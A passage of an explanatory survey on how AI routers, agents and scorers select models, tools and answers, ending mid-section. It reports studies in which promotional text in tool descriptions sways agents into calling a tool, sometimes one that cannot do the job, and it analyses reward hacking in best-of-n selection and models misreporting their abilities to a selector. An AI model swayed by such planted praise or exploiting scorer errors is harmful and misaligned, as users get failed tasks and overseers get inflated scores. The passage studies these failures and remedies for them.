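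*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses how one expert can come to dominate the routing. In its equations, each training step changes an expert's output in proportion to the probability the router assigns to that expert. If two experts have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the first expert's output changes nine times as fast. An expert that starts slightly more useful can therefore get a larger share of the routing and training, which can make it more useful still.

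The router's own learning also slows down. When an expert's probability is close to zero, changing its output barely affects the result, so the router gets only a weak signal about whether to use it more. If there are two experts and the neglected one has a constant advantage, it takes about nine times as long to reach 50% from 0.1% as from 1%. Under multiplicative weights, it would take only 1.5 times as long.

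Xu and colleagues prove that, in this simplified model, every expert keeps some share forever if all of them can freely adjust their outputs towards the same target. As the combined output approaches the target, the error that drives the learning disappears, so the probabilities stop changing before any reaches zero. But a share can still be very small, and one expert can dominate for a long time before the system settles.

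They also trained pairs of transformer networks to see what helps a neglected expert recover. In one network of each pair, they removed the part of the router's learning signal that contrasts the neglected expert with a comparison expert on a particular class of inputs. Recovery then took longer, whether or not each expert had a limit on how many inputs it could take.

A router can come to select one expert far more often than another even if they are equally good. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) studies two identical experts. Each time the router selects one, that expert's score rises by a small amount proportional to a, while both scores slowly decay at a rate γ. A temperature T determines how strongly the router favours the higher score. If a is below 2γT, the split of selections always returns to 50–50. Above that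 threshold, an even split is unstable and one expert pulls ahead by chance. The split settles at about 75–25 when a is 10% above the threshold, and at about 98–2 when a is twice the threshold.

The imbalance is then hard to reverse. At twice the threshold, the router would switch to the neglected expert only if that expert had an outside advantage of about 27% of *a*.

Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use of experts. In a small experiment by Kiselev, weak penalties made almost no difference, but stronger ones evened out the load and reduced the model's error. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that, as a side effect, common penalties made the router's internal descriptions of different experts nearly three times more similar.

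A takeover can also happen because the router lacks information it needs. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasting models in which one expert ended up with every input, and a different expert took over from one training run to the next. The forecasting model rescales its data before it reaches the router, which removes the average level and variability that the router needs to tell inputs apart. Twelve standard remedies, tested in 720 runs, closed only 10.9% of the gap in forecasting error. Giving the router the original data fixed the problem.

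All of this evidence concerns experts inside one network. Separate language models behind a router don't share a training process, so the loop would have to arise some other way. For example, a developer might use the conversations a model handles to train it further, perhaps on users' approval, and popular models would then also get more training data.

### Routers that overuse expensive models

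*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found that routers often use an expensive model when a cheaper one would do as well. On RouterBench, a public set of queries with recorded answers from 11 models, several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it. An ideal router, given every result in advance and choosing the cheapest of equally good models, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

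Such ties are common. On three of the four benchmarks in the study, more than 93% of test queries had at least two equally good options at different prices. But ties alone don't explain why routers choose the more expensive option.

Lai and colleagues split each model's predicted score into its average over all queries and a part specific to the query. They first simulated routers whose scores contained only random noise. In ties, these routers chose the more expensive model about half the time. When models that had done well on the training data got a small bonus, the routers chose the more expensive model 68% to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers shuffled the bonuses randomly among the models, the figure went back to about 50%.

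Real routers showed the same pattern. One based on regression chose the expensive model in 97.6% of these cases. It did so in 98.6% of them when it used only the average part of its scores, and in close to 50% when it used only the query-specific part. Two other types of router also chose the expensive model close to 50% of the time when they used only the query-specific part.

The average part of a model's score is its track record. It raises the strong model's score even on queries where using a stronger model makes no difference. This can happen because routers predict results for individual queries poorly and rely on averages instead. For example, a router that looks up similar past queries favours expensive models more when it averages over more queries.

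Ignoring track records isn't a good solution. When Lai and colleagues removed the average part, the routers often made more mistakes, because the strong model is better on many queries. They instead trained a router to rank models by quality and to prefer the cheaper one only when quality is equal or nearly equal. This made routing cheaper while keeping quality competitive.

By their definition, overpayment happens only when the expensive model's answer is about as good as the best affordable one. The expensive model therefore gains influence without making the system less accurate, and the harm is wasted money.

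### Routers that misjudge difficulty

Wang and colleagues, at the AI company Fastino Labs, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They used 800 queries from eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work. For comparison, they built a router that chose at random between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the probabilities set so that it cost the same as the router under test.

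Every commercial router scored lower than random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 13 of the 14 settings. The exception was a router that Wang and colleagues had fitted to their own training data. The routers also failed to beat a random choice between models they had access to, so newer models don't explain the result.

The routers' choices depended little on query difficulty, which the study measured by how many of 26 models got a query wrong. On a scale where 1 means that harder queries always go to more capable models and 0 means no relationship, no router scored above 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all the queries from a given source to the same model, whether easy or hard. In five settings, the routers tended to send queries with longer answers to cheaper models, although those queries were usually harder.

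Much of this may be a reasonable response to how people evaluate routers. The usual test rewards correct answers per dollar, so the strong model is worth its price only where it is much more likely to succeed than the cheap one. Wang and colleagues use a standard formula from exam theory in which this advantage is greatest on moderately hard queries. For example, the cheap model might have a 27% chance of answering such a query correctly and the strong one a 73% chance, a gap of 46 points. On a much harder query, the chances might be 0.7% and 4.7%, a gap of only 4 points.

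The test also rewards using the strong model where its answers are short and therefore cheap, which Wang and colleagues call "accuracy hacking". In one comparison, they sent the strong model only the 20% of queries with the shortest expected answers. The system got 59.5% of all queries right, 1.6 percentage points less than when the strong model received the hardest 20%, and cost only 1.5% as much.

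They then designed a router that does send harder queries to the stronger model, but it was no more accurate than random choice at the same cost. They conclude that a router can add little once a pool contains only two well-chosen models.

### Prediction error or influence-seeking?

Neither study shows influence-seeking. The models in both were fixed, and nothing they wrote depended on how the router worked. Lai and colleagues traced the overuse of expensive models to the way routers estimate scores, and they reproduced the bias in a simulation that used no language models to route. Wang and colleagues attributed most of their results to what the usual test rewards and to a poor choice of models.

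However, these biases create incentives for developers. If routers rely on averages, raising a model's average benchmark score could bring it queries on which it has no advantage. If routers favour short answers from expensive models, shortening such a model's answers could also bring it more queries, whether or not the answers improve. Neither study tested whether developers respond to these incentives.

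To detect influence-seeking, researchers would have to change what the router rewards and see whether the models' outputs change with it. The closest evidence so far comes from experiments on tools rather than models, in which editing a tool's description made AI agents choose it more often.

### When the provider and the user want different models

Even a router that predicts perfectly may not serve the user. Mahmood analyses a game between a provider, who has a standard model and a reasoning model, and a user who pays a fixed subscription. The provider decides which model gets the task and whether to move it to the reasoning model after a failure. If an attempt fails, the user can try again or give up. The provider pays for every attempt and loses something if the user, who may then cancel the subscription, gives up. The user benefits from success but has to wait for every attempt.

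Suppose success is worth 1 to the user, and the two models look like this, with waiting time converted into the same units as money:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 40% | 90% |
| Provider's cost per attempt | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| User's cost of waiting per attempt | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Average attempts until success | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Provider's average total cost | 0.25 | 0.50 |
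| User's average total cost of waiting | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With either model, each attempt is worth the wait, so the user keeps trying until one succeeds. The provider saves money by using the standard model even though it fails more often, but the user would be better off with the reasoning model (0.60 versus 0.50). The provider's and user's interests match when the model that costs the provider less per success also makes the user wait less per success.

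The provider may even save money by making its models slower. Suppose it loses 0.10 when a user gives up. If it slows both models so much that another attempt isn't worth the wait, the user leaves after the first failure. The provider's average cost with the standard model then falls from 0.25 to 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16, while the user's chance of eventually succeeding falls from nearly 100% to 40%. In this example, slowing the models saves the provider money only if losing a user costs it less than 0.25, the average cost of one success with the standard model.

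These results are theoretical, and Mahmood presents no evidence that any provider slows its models on purpose. The analysis assumes that users know the routing policy and that each attempt has the same chance of success, but a model that has failed once may well repeat its mistake. It also assumes that users can tell when an answer is right. If they accept wrong answers, the provider saves the cost of another attempt, and a less accurate model looks cheaper than it is.

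Mahmood suggests that providers could offer guarantees or let users choose the model. ChatGPT's thinking controls now give users part of that choice, though the options depend on their plan.

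## Gaming a selection rule versus becoming better

A developer who knows what a router rewards can build a better model, or can game the router by changing only what it observes. Researchers have studied this kind of gaming under the name "strategic classification", mostly in people, such as students applying to universities or borrowers seeking loans. Their results also apply to developers who want a router to pick their model or an AI agent to call their tool.

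*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict which applicants will do well. But once parents knew this, they could fill the attic with books that nobody reads, and the number would no longer predict how well applicants do.

### Raising the bar

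Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting candidates, and a "Contestant" who sees the rule may change a candidate's observable features, at a cost that both players know. The Contestant makes the lowest-cost change that gets the candidate accepted, unless that cost exceeds the value of acceptance. The Jury wants its decisions to match the candidates' original quality, so it has to choose a rule that accounts for these changes.

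Suppose a router admits any tool whose developer describes its capability as at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. (A tool is a program that an AI model can call, such as a weather service.) The developer gains 1 if the tool is selected and loses 5 for each unit of exaggeration. Developers will therefore exaggerate by up to 0.2, so any tool with a true capability above 0.6 gets in.

The router can respond by raising the bar to 1.0. Only tools with a true capability above 0.8, the intended cutoff, can then get in. But their developers now have to exaggerate too. The developer of a tool with a capability of 0.9 must overstate it by 0.1, which lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5.

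Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that good candidates must pay to get in the "social burden". If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the example works out as follows:

| Bar | Share of tools that get in | Of these, share below 0.8 | Average cost for tools above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 33% | 0.125 |
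| 1.0 | 20% | 0% | 0.50 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of cost functions. Whenever a stricter rule is more accurate than the rule the selector would use for honest candidates, it also increases the burden on good candidates. They suggest that the right threshold will often lie between the two extremes.

The burden can also be uneven. A developer who loses 10 per unit of exaggeration, perhaps because it has a reputation to protect, can exaggerate by only 0.1 before the loss outweighs the gain. If the bar is 1.0, its tools need a capability above 0.9 to get in, while its rivals' tools need only 0.8. A developer who refuses to exaggerate needs a perfect tool to get in.

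Raising the bar works only if exaggeration costs enough. If it cost less than 1 per unit, even a useless tool could profitably claim a capability of 1.0, and no bar would separate good tools from bad ones. The router also needs at least a rough estimate of the cost. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even with an inaccurate estimate of the spammers' costs.

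Another option is to keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution. Rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) also points out that candidates who can't see the rule respond to their guess about it, so the selector no longer knows what they will do.

### When effort goes into improvement

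The analysis so far has treated every change as gaming, but a developer might also respond to a higher standard by building a better tool. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a rule can lead to this kind of improvement.

They use the example of a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework only. If the grade depends on the test alone, cheating raises the grade most. If the two count equally, studying raises it most, because it adds 4 points in total while cheating or copying adds 3. With these numbers, studying is the best choice as long as each mark counts less than twice as much as the other.

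Whether a grading scheme can encourage studying depends on whether the student could get the same marks in less time without it. Replacing an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so the student would lose 20 minutes by not studying. But if an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying would replace it. The student would then do better not to study under any grading scheme in which higher marks mean a higher grade.

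Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If no such time-saving swap exists, some weighted sum of the marks will get the student to spend all their time studying, so the teacher never needs a more complicated grading rule. Whether such weights exist doesn't depend on how much time the student has or how quickly the returns to effort diminish, though the right weights may.

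A router could use the same idea by ranking models on both benchmark accuracy and user approval. Training a model on questions that resemble the benchmark raises the first score, and making it flatter users raises the second. Better reasoning may raise both, so it may improve a model's ranking the most even if it isn't the quickest way to raise either score. This approach fails if a single trick raises both scores faster than better reasoning does. For example, a confident tone might earn higher ratings from both users and a judge model that grades the benchmark. Changing the weights on the two scores wouldn't help then, and the router would need another measure that the trick doesn't raise.

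The analysis assumes the evaluator knows how much each activity raises each score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to yes-or-no decisions and to candidates who don't fully understand the rule.

### Why the difference depends on causes

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines a candidate's response to a rule as improvement if it raises the candidate's true quality, and as gaming if it changes the decision but not the quality.

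Their example is a company that hires programmers and notices that the good ones contribute more to open-source software. The company's records could look the same whether contributing makes people better programmers or good programmers just happen to contribute more. Rewarding contributions will produce better programmers in the first case, but only more contributions in the second.

A router's developers might find that models that show more of their working are right more often. This could be because writing out the steps helps a model reason, or because stronger models tend to write more. In the second case, a router that rewards visible working will get longer answers that are no more accurate.

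Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that produce improvement requires solving this kind of causal problem. Suppose you had a method that always found such a rule when one existed. You could use it to look for a rule that raises skill among people who can change only their open-source contributions. If it found one, contributions must affect skill. If it found none, and you already knew that one of the two directly affects the other, then skill must affect contributions. Observational data alone generally can't settle the direction of the effect, so the method must rely on other information. The proof assumes that changing a cause in the right way can always raise its effect.

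Whether a selection rule leads to improvement depends on how hard it is to improve compared with gaming the rule, as well as on whether the rule rewards causes of quality. A test score doesn't cause knowledge, but a rule based on it can still lead students to learn if studying is the easiest way to raise it.

Miller and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't make good rules impossible, because experiments can reveal causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes methods that learn about causes from how people respond to a series of published rules, though these methods predict a number rather than make yes-or-no decisions. A router's operator has an easier option. A university can't test the same applicant with and without the extra books, but the operator can give the old and new versions of a model the same questions with known answers and see whether accuracy rose along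 with the score.

### Comparing promises with results

When a system selects repeatedly, it can also check whether components perform as described. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that picks one of K agents in each round. Each agent knows how well it suits the current query, reports a list of features to the system, and aims to be selected as often as possible. The reward depends on the chosen agent's true features, which the system never sees. Unlike the forecasters discussed earlier, these agents misreport facts about themselves, and they can do so without using any resources, which the developers in the 0.8 example could not.

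Ordinary algorithms do badly here. If the system always picks the agent with the best reported features, every agent reports the best features possible. The system then chooses at random, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the same happens with LinUCB, a standard algorithm that learns how features translate into reward.

Their solution borrows the "grim trigger" from game theory, a strategy of cooperating until the other player cheats and then never again. When the system already knows how features translate into reward, it works like this:

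1. Pick the remaining agent whose reported features imply the highest reward.
2. For that agent, add up the rewards its reports implied in the rounds when the system picked it, and the rewards it actually delivered.
3. If the first total exceeds the second by more than 2√(n ln T), remove the agent permanently. Here n is the number of times the system has picked it and T is the total number of rounds.

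The margin protects honest agents from bad luck. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.7 on average lasts about 920 selections. One that exaggerates by only 0.05 will probably survive, because catching it would take about 14,700 selections.

Under this rule, honesty is nearly the best strategy when the other agents are honest, because misreporting gains an agent at most about √T extra selections (ignoring constants and logarithms). Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the regret in every Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. The bound is of order K²√(KT ln T), so the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

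This guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of rounds. With ten agents, and ignoring constants, the bound is larger than the number of rounds T until T reaches about 1.4 million. Much of the bound comes from the punishment, because the system loses whatever a removed agent was best at. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the true dependence on the number of agents is much weaker.

A second version handles the case where the system doesn't know how features translate into reward. It estimates this relationship separately for each agent, then compares a cautious estimate of what the agent promised with a generous estimate of what it delivered. It has to use the estimates from the time of each promise, because re-estimating afterwards would fit the promises to the results and miss the exaggeration.

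In simulations, five agents adjusted their reported features over 20 runs of 10,000 rounds each. LinUCB did better than the grim trigger at first, while the agents were honest, but by the end it was almost as bad as choosing at random. The grim trigger did about equally well throughout. Agents still misreported their features under it, but this had little effect on which agents it picked.

### Under-reporting

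These guarantees assume that agents never make themselves look worse than they are, but Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which an agent gains by doing so. In a version for AI tools, half the queries are about code and half are about law, in random order. Tool A always succeeds on code and never on law, while tool B succeeds on a quarter of each.

If tool A's reports imply a 50% success rate on every query, the system will always pick it over B. These reports understate A's success rate on code and overstate it on law, but the errors cancel out. A succeeds on half of all queries, which matches its reports, so the trigger never fires. Using A for code and B for law would have succeeded on 62.5% of queries.

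In the model, the system can't detect this because it has only the agents' reports. A real router can usually read the query, so it could keep separate records for code and law, which would show that A always fails on law.

### Checking agents against each other

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2025) propose a different check in *COBRA*. To test an agent, the system uses only the other agents' data to estimate how features translate into reward, so the agent can't influence the standard it has to meet. As in the grim trigger, the system removes the agent if a low estimate of the reward it promised exceeds a high estimate of the reward it delivered.

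This check requires agents to be homogeneous, meaning that any two agents with the same true features have the same expected reward. For language models, two with the same listed benchmark score, speciality and speed would have to do equally well on a given query. That seems unlikely for models with different training. An honest model that did worse than its listed features usually imply could look as if it had exaggerated them, and the system might remove it.

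Even when agents are homogeneous, judging one of them requires enough data from the others about similar features. If only one model offers Finnish translation, data from the rest are little help in judging how good it should be. Verma and colleagues measure this with a number C, the largest factor by which the system's uncertainty grows when it leaves out one agent's data. With N agents, d features and T rounds, the regret is at most of order Cd√T + √(NT), ignoring logarithms. If C grows as fast as √T, the bound grows in proportion to T and guarantees nothing. They give an example in which an agent with no comparable rivals keeps exaggerating and gains a number of selections proportional to T.

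The bound also requires that agents not under-report or collude, and that the system's optimistic estimate for an agent never fall below the reward the agent's exaggerated features would bring if they were real. Persistent exaggeration can break this last condition.

COBRA had lower regret than the grim trigger in Verma and colleagues' simulations, both when all five agents were honest and when one exaggerated. But the simulated agents all shared one reward function, so these tests don't show how COBRA would perform with models that differ.

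### How descriptions sway AI agents

Many AI agents choose tools by reading descriptions that the tools' providers wrote. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how easily a provider could exploit this. They took 258 test cases from a public benchmark, each with a user's request and one suitable tool. They added a second tool to each case that worked identically but had an edited description, and counted how often a model called each tool correctly. The table shows the edited tool's rate first and the original's second.

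| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 58% vs 45% | 38% vs 38% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 55% vs 42% | 39% vs 37% |
| A usage example | 47% vs 42% | 47% vs 29% |
| "This function is actively maintained" | 80% vs 19% | 48% vs 27% |
| A claim to be the most effective tool, with advice to call it whenever possible | 78% vs 11% | 67% vs 9% |
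| All of these, plus a longer description | 76% vs 6% | 70% vs 6% |

GPT-4.1 used the tool with the combined edit 12 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 11 times as often. The models sometimes called both tools, so the two rates can overlap. Across ten models, claiming to be the most effective tool always increased a tool's use. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly called the tool with this claim in 87% of cases and never correctly called the original.

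The order of the tools also mattered. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 called the first tool correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, so Faghih and colleagues ran every case in both orders.

The edits changed which tool the models used but hardly affected how often they succeeded. GPT-4.1 made a correct call in 80.6% of cases with the combined edit, compared with 81.0% when the descriptions were identical. This is expected, since the two tools did the same thing. The experiment shows that a provider can gain influence without improving its tool, but it wasn't designed to test whether this harms users.

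### When praise leads to the wrong tool

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether praise can make an agent choose a tool that can't do the job. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model saw a request and two tools and had to call exactly one. Wang added up to four kinds of praise to one tool's description, such as calling the tool "world-class" or saying that well-known software architects vouched for it. None of the praise made a checkable claim about what the tool could do.

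With all four kinds, the share of trials in which the model picked the praised tool rose by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. In application areas Wang had set aside until the end, the increases were 35 and 31 points. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative.

Praise never led either model to pick a tool that lacked the language or region the request needed. But it did make the system less accurate when the praised tool's numerical limit was too low for the task. In those cases, full praise raised nano's rate of picking the tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In one task, the agent needed to handle a 300 MB file and could choose a tool with a 5 MB limit or one with a 2 GB limit. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

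Providers have a strong incentive to add praise. With nano, full praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23. If two equally good tools compete and only one has praise, the praised tool gets about 96% of the calls. If both have it, each gets half, and both providers have wasted the effort. Neither has an incentive to stop, though, because a provider that dropped its praise while the other kept it would fall to about 4%. Writing a few flattering sentences takes almost no effort, so a higher bar for descriptions wouldn't work here as it did in the 0.8 example.

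### Remedies that Wang tested

In an earlier, exploratory experiment with five models, Wang tried three additions meant to make the models less susceptible to sales language. The table shows each addition's effect, in percentage points, on how often the models picked the tool with the sales-heavy description.

| Model | "Sponsored" label | Star rating | Warning in the agent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
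| DeepSeek-V3 | −3 | −13 | +1 |
| o4-mini | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −29 | −15 | −12 |

The warning that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude. The label strongly affected every model except DeepSeek-V3, but most models still favoured the sales-heavy tool.

Changing the format of the descriptions helped nano pick the capable tool. When numerical limits appeared in ordinary prose alongside praise for the weaker tool, nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time. Putting the limits in separate fields raised this to 75%, and also removing the praise raised it to 88%. With ordinary prose and no praise, nano picked the capable tool 84% of the time, so it could compare the numbers well enough when the praise was absent. For mini, only removing the praise helped.

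Wang recommends that tool registries list limits in separate fields, hide sales text from agents and shuffle the order of tools. But a registry would also need to check that the fields are true, which Wang didn't test. The models in both studies are small or no longer current, and the researchers wrote the edits themselves, so we don't know how strongly today's best models respond to praise or how often real providers use it this way.

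### How much a track record would help

Both studies measured choices based mainly on descriptions. Faghih and colleagues argue that agents need information about how tools have behaved in practice, which other agents could supply through a trusted third party or a shared protocol, but they didn't test this. The star rating in Wang's experiment is the closest thing to a track record in either study. It reduced the effect of sales language in all five models, but ratings would still need a reliable source.

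A rough calculation suggests that an accurate record could correct a misleading description with fairly few lost answers. Suppose an agent starts out 12 times as likely to choose the edited tool as its rival, then updates the weights using Hedge with η = 0.1. If the rival is right 10 percentage points more often, its weight catches up after about 250 queries. By the time the rival has nearly all the weight, the agent has given about 19 fewer correct answers than it would have from an even start. If the gap is only 1 point, the rival takes about 2,500 queries to catch up, but the total loss is still about 19 answers because each choice of the edited tool loses less accuracy on average.

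This assumes full feedback. With bandit feedback, the agent would take longer because it would at first call the rival only about once in 13 queries. If the two tools are equally good, as in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, the edited tool keeps its lead indefinitely. That is unfair to the rival's provider but doesn't harm users.

A new tool also has no track record, so its description still matters. A provider could relist a tool with a bad record under another name, which would also undermine the grim trigger's threat of permanent removal. The grim trigger can catch a tool that is advertised as 90% successful but succeeds only 70% of the time, but it has trouble with praise like "world-class", which doesn't promise any particular result.

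An overall success rate can hide the failures that Wang found. An email tool limited to three recipients will have an excellent record if most emails go to one or two people, but it will still fail when someone needs to write to 120. To predict such a failure, the agent would need records for similar tasks or a reliable statement of the limit.

The record must also measure whether the tool's output was right. The benchmark that Faghih and colleagues used checks only whether the model called a suitable tool with the correct inputs. If a shared record did the same, a weather service that returned plausible but wrong forecasts could get a perfect score.

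## Best-of-n selection and the errors of the scorer

A selection rule can favour bad answers even when nobody tries to game it. In best-of-n, a scorer picks one of n answers from the same model. The chosen answer tends to be worse than its score suggests, and under some conditions a larger n makes it even worse.

### Why the winner's score is too high

An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and usually both reasons contribute. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

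Write an answer's score as

score = true quality + error,

and suppose that the two are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they vary equally, a high score is on average half quality and half error, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. The table gives averages for the winning answer.

| n | Score | True quality | Error | True quality with a perfect scorer |
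|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The error in the winner's score grows with n, but so does the winner's true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that this holds for normal errors of any size. If the errors had four times the variance of quality, 80% of the winner's lead would be error and 20% would be true quality, and both amounts would still grow with n. Errors of this kind reduce the gain from extra samples but don't make the selected answers worse.

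### When a larger n does harm

True quality can fall only if the highest scores are a sign of error more than of quality. This can happen if the scorer occasionally makes enormous mistakes.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right (quality 1) and half are wrong (quality 0). If an answer scores 10, the scorer's error is 9 if the answer is right and 10 if it is wrong. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than one of 9, so the answer is almost certainly right. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score is little evidence that the answer is right. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right.

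| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

A larger n produces a higher winning score, which moves the winner down the table. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general pattern for independent errors when true quality has an upper limit. As n grows, the winner's quality approaches that limit under normal errors and levels off below it under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, the winner eventually becomes no better than a random answer.

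Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. True value kept rising when the scorer's errors were normally distributed. When the errors came from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose much above its starting level. Best-of-n has some protection because it can make any answer at most n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe collapse that reinforcement learning can suffer under some heavy-tailed rewards.

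Normally distributed errors can also harm best-of-n selection if they vary more for bad answers than for good ones. In the example above, suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being right, but one that scores 6 has less than a 0.1% chance. Best-of-n then picks a right answer 59% of the time at n = 2, 47% at n = 10 and 11% at n = 100, compared with 50% for picking at random.

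The scorer may also have learned a rule that fails at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

### Early measurements

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers, and then used these scorers for best-of-n. The large model's rating of the winners rose at first and later fell. It followed the curve

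true score = d × (α − β × d), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection moves the output from the model's usual answers. It grows slowly, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. The constant α reflects the initial gain and β reflects the later damage, and the formula peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to scorers failing on unusual answers, since independent normal errors can't produce one.

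They also found that more preference data helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score they reached, with n up to 8,192, grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each doubling of the data therefore adds slightly less than the one before.

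In both studies, the "true" score is a large model's rating. If that model rates long or confident answers above correct ones, the experiments treat the long or confident answers as better.

### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues study how the true reward changes as n grows. They rank all the answers a model might give by score, and u is an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n × u^(n−1), so a larger n shifts the choice towards higher-scoring answers. They prove that as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. Reward hacking is the case where it rises and then falls.

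They state the theorem for any true reward that stays within fixed limits, but it fails for some of these rewards. Suppose answers are right if the scorer ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 41% of the time at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 99% at n = 500, so its accuracy rises, falls and rises again. Gui and colleagues prove a version that avoids this problem. They show that the performance of best-of-n changes direction no more often as n grows than true quality does as rank rises. If true quality rises with rank and then falls, best-of-n therefore has a single peak, though this may be at n = 1. If true quality never falls as rank rises, increasing n never lowers performance.

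For example, suppose an answer's chance of being right equals its percentile in the scorer's ranking, except that the top 5% are all wrong. Accuracy is 45% with a single answer, peaks at 62% when n = 4, and falls to 7% when n = 50. The scorer ranks the other 95% of answers perfectly, but as n grows, best-of-n picks from the top 5% more often.

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for this peak:

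1. Collect a sample of answers with both the scorer's rating and the true reward r.
2. Replace each rating with its percentile u.
3. Find the n at which the average of r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) over all percentiles is zero. This is where a slightly larger n would neither raise nor lower the true reward.
4. Round n to a whole number.

In the example, step 3 gives 3.94, which rounds to 4. The algorithm can also tune "soft" best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but favours higher scores. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the scorer misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a prompt. From about n = 50 upward, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

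HedgeTune needs true rewards for its sample. An operator can pay experts once to label it, or use a stronger model as a judge, but the tuned n is only as good as those labels. The tuned n may also be wrong for queries unlike those in the sample.

### Penalising unusual answers

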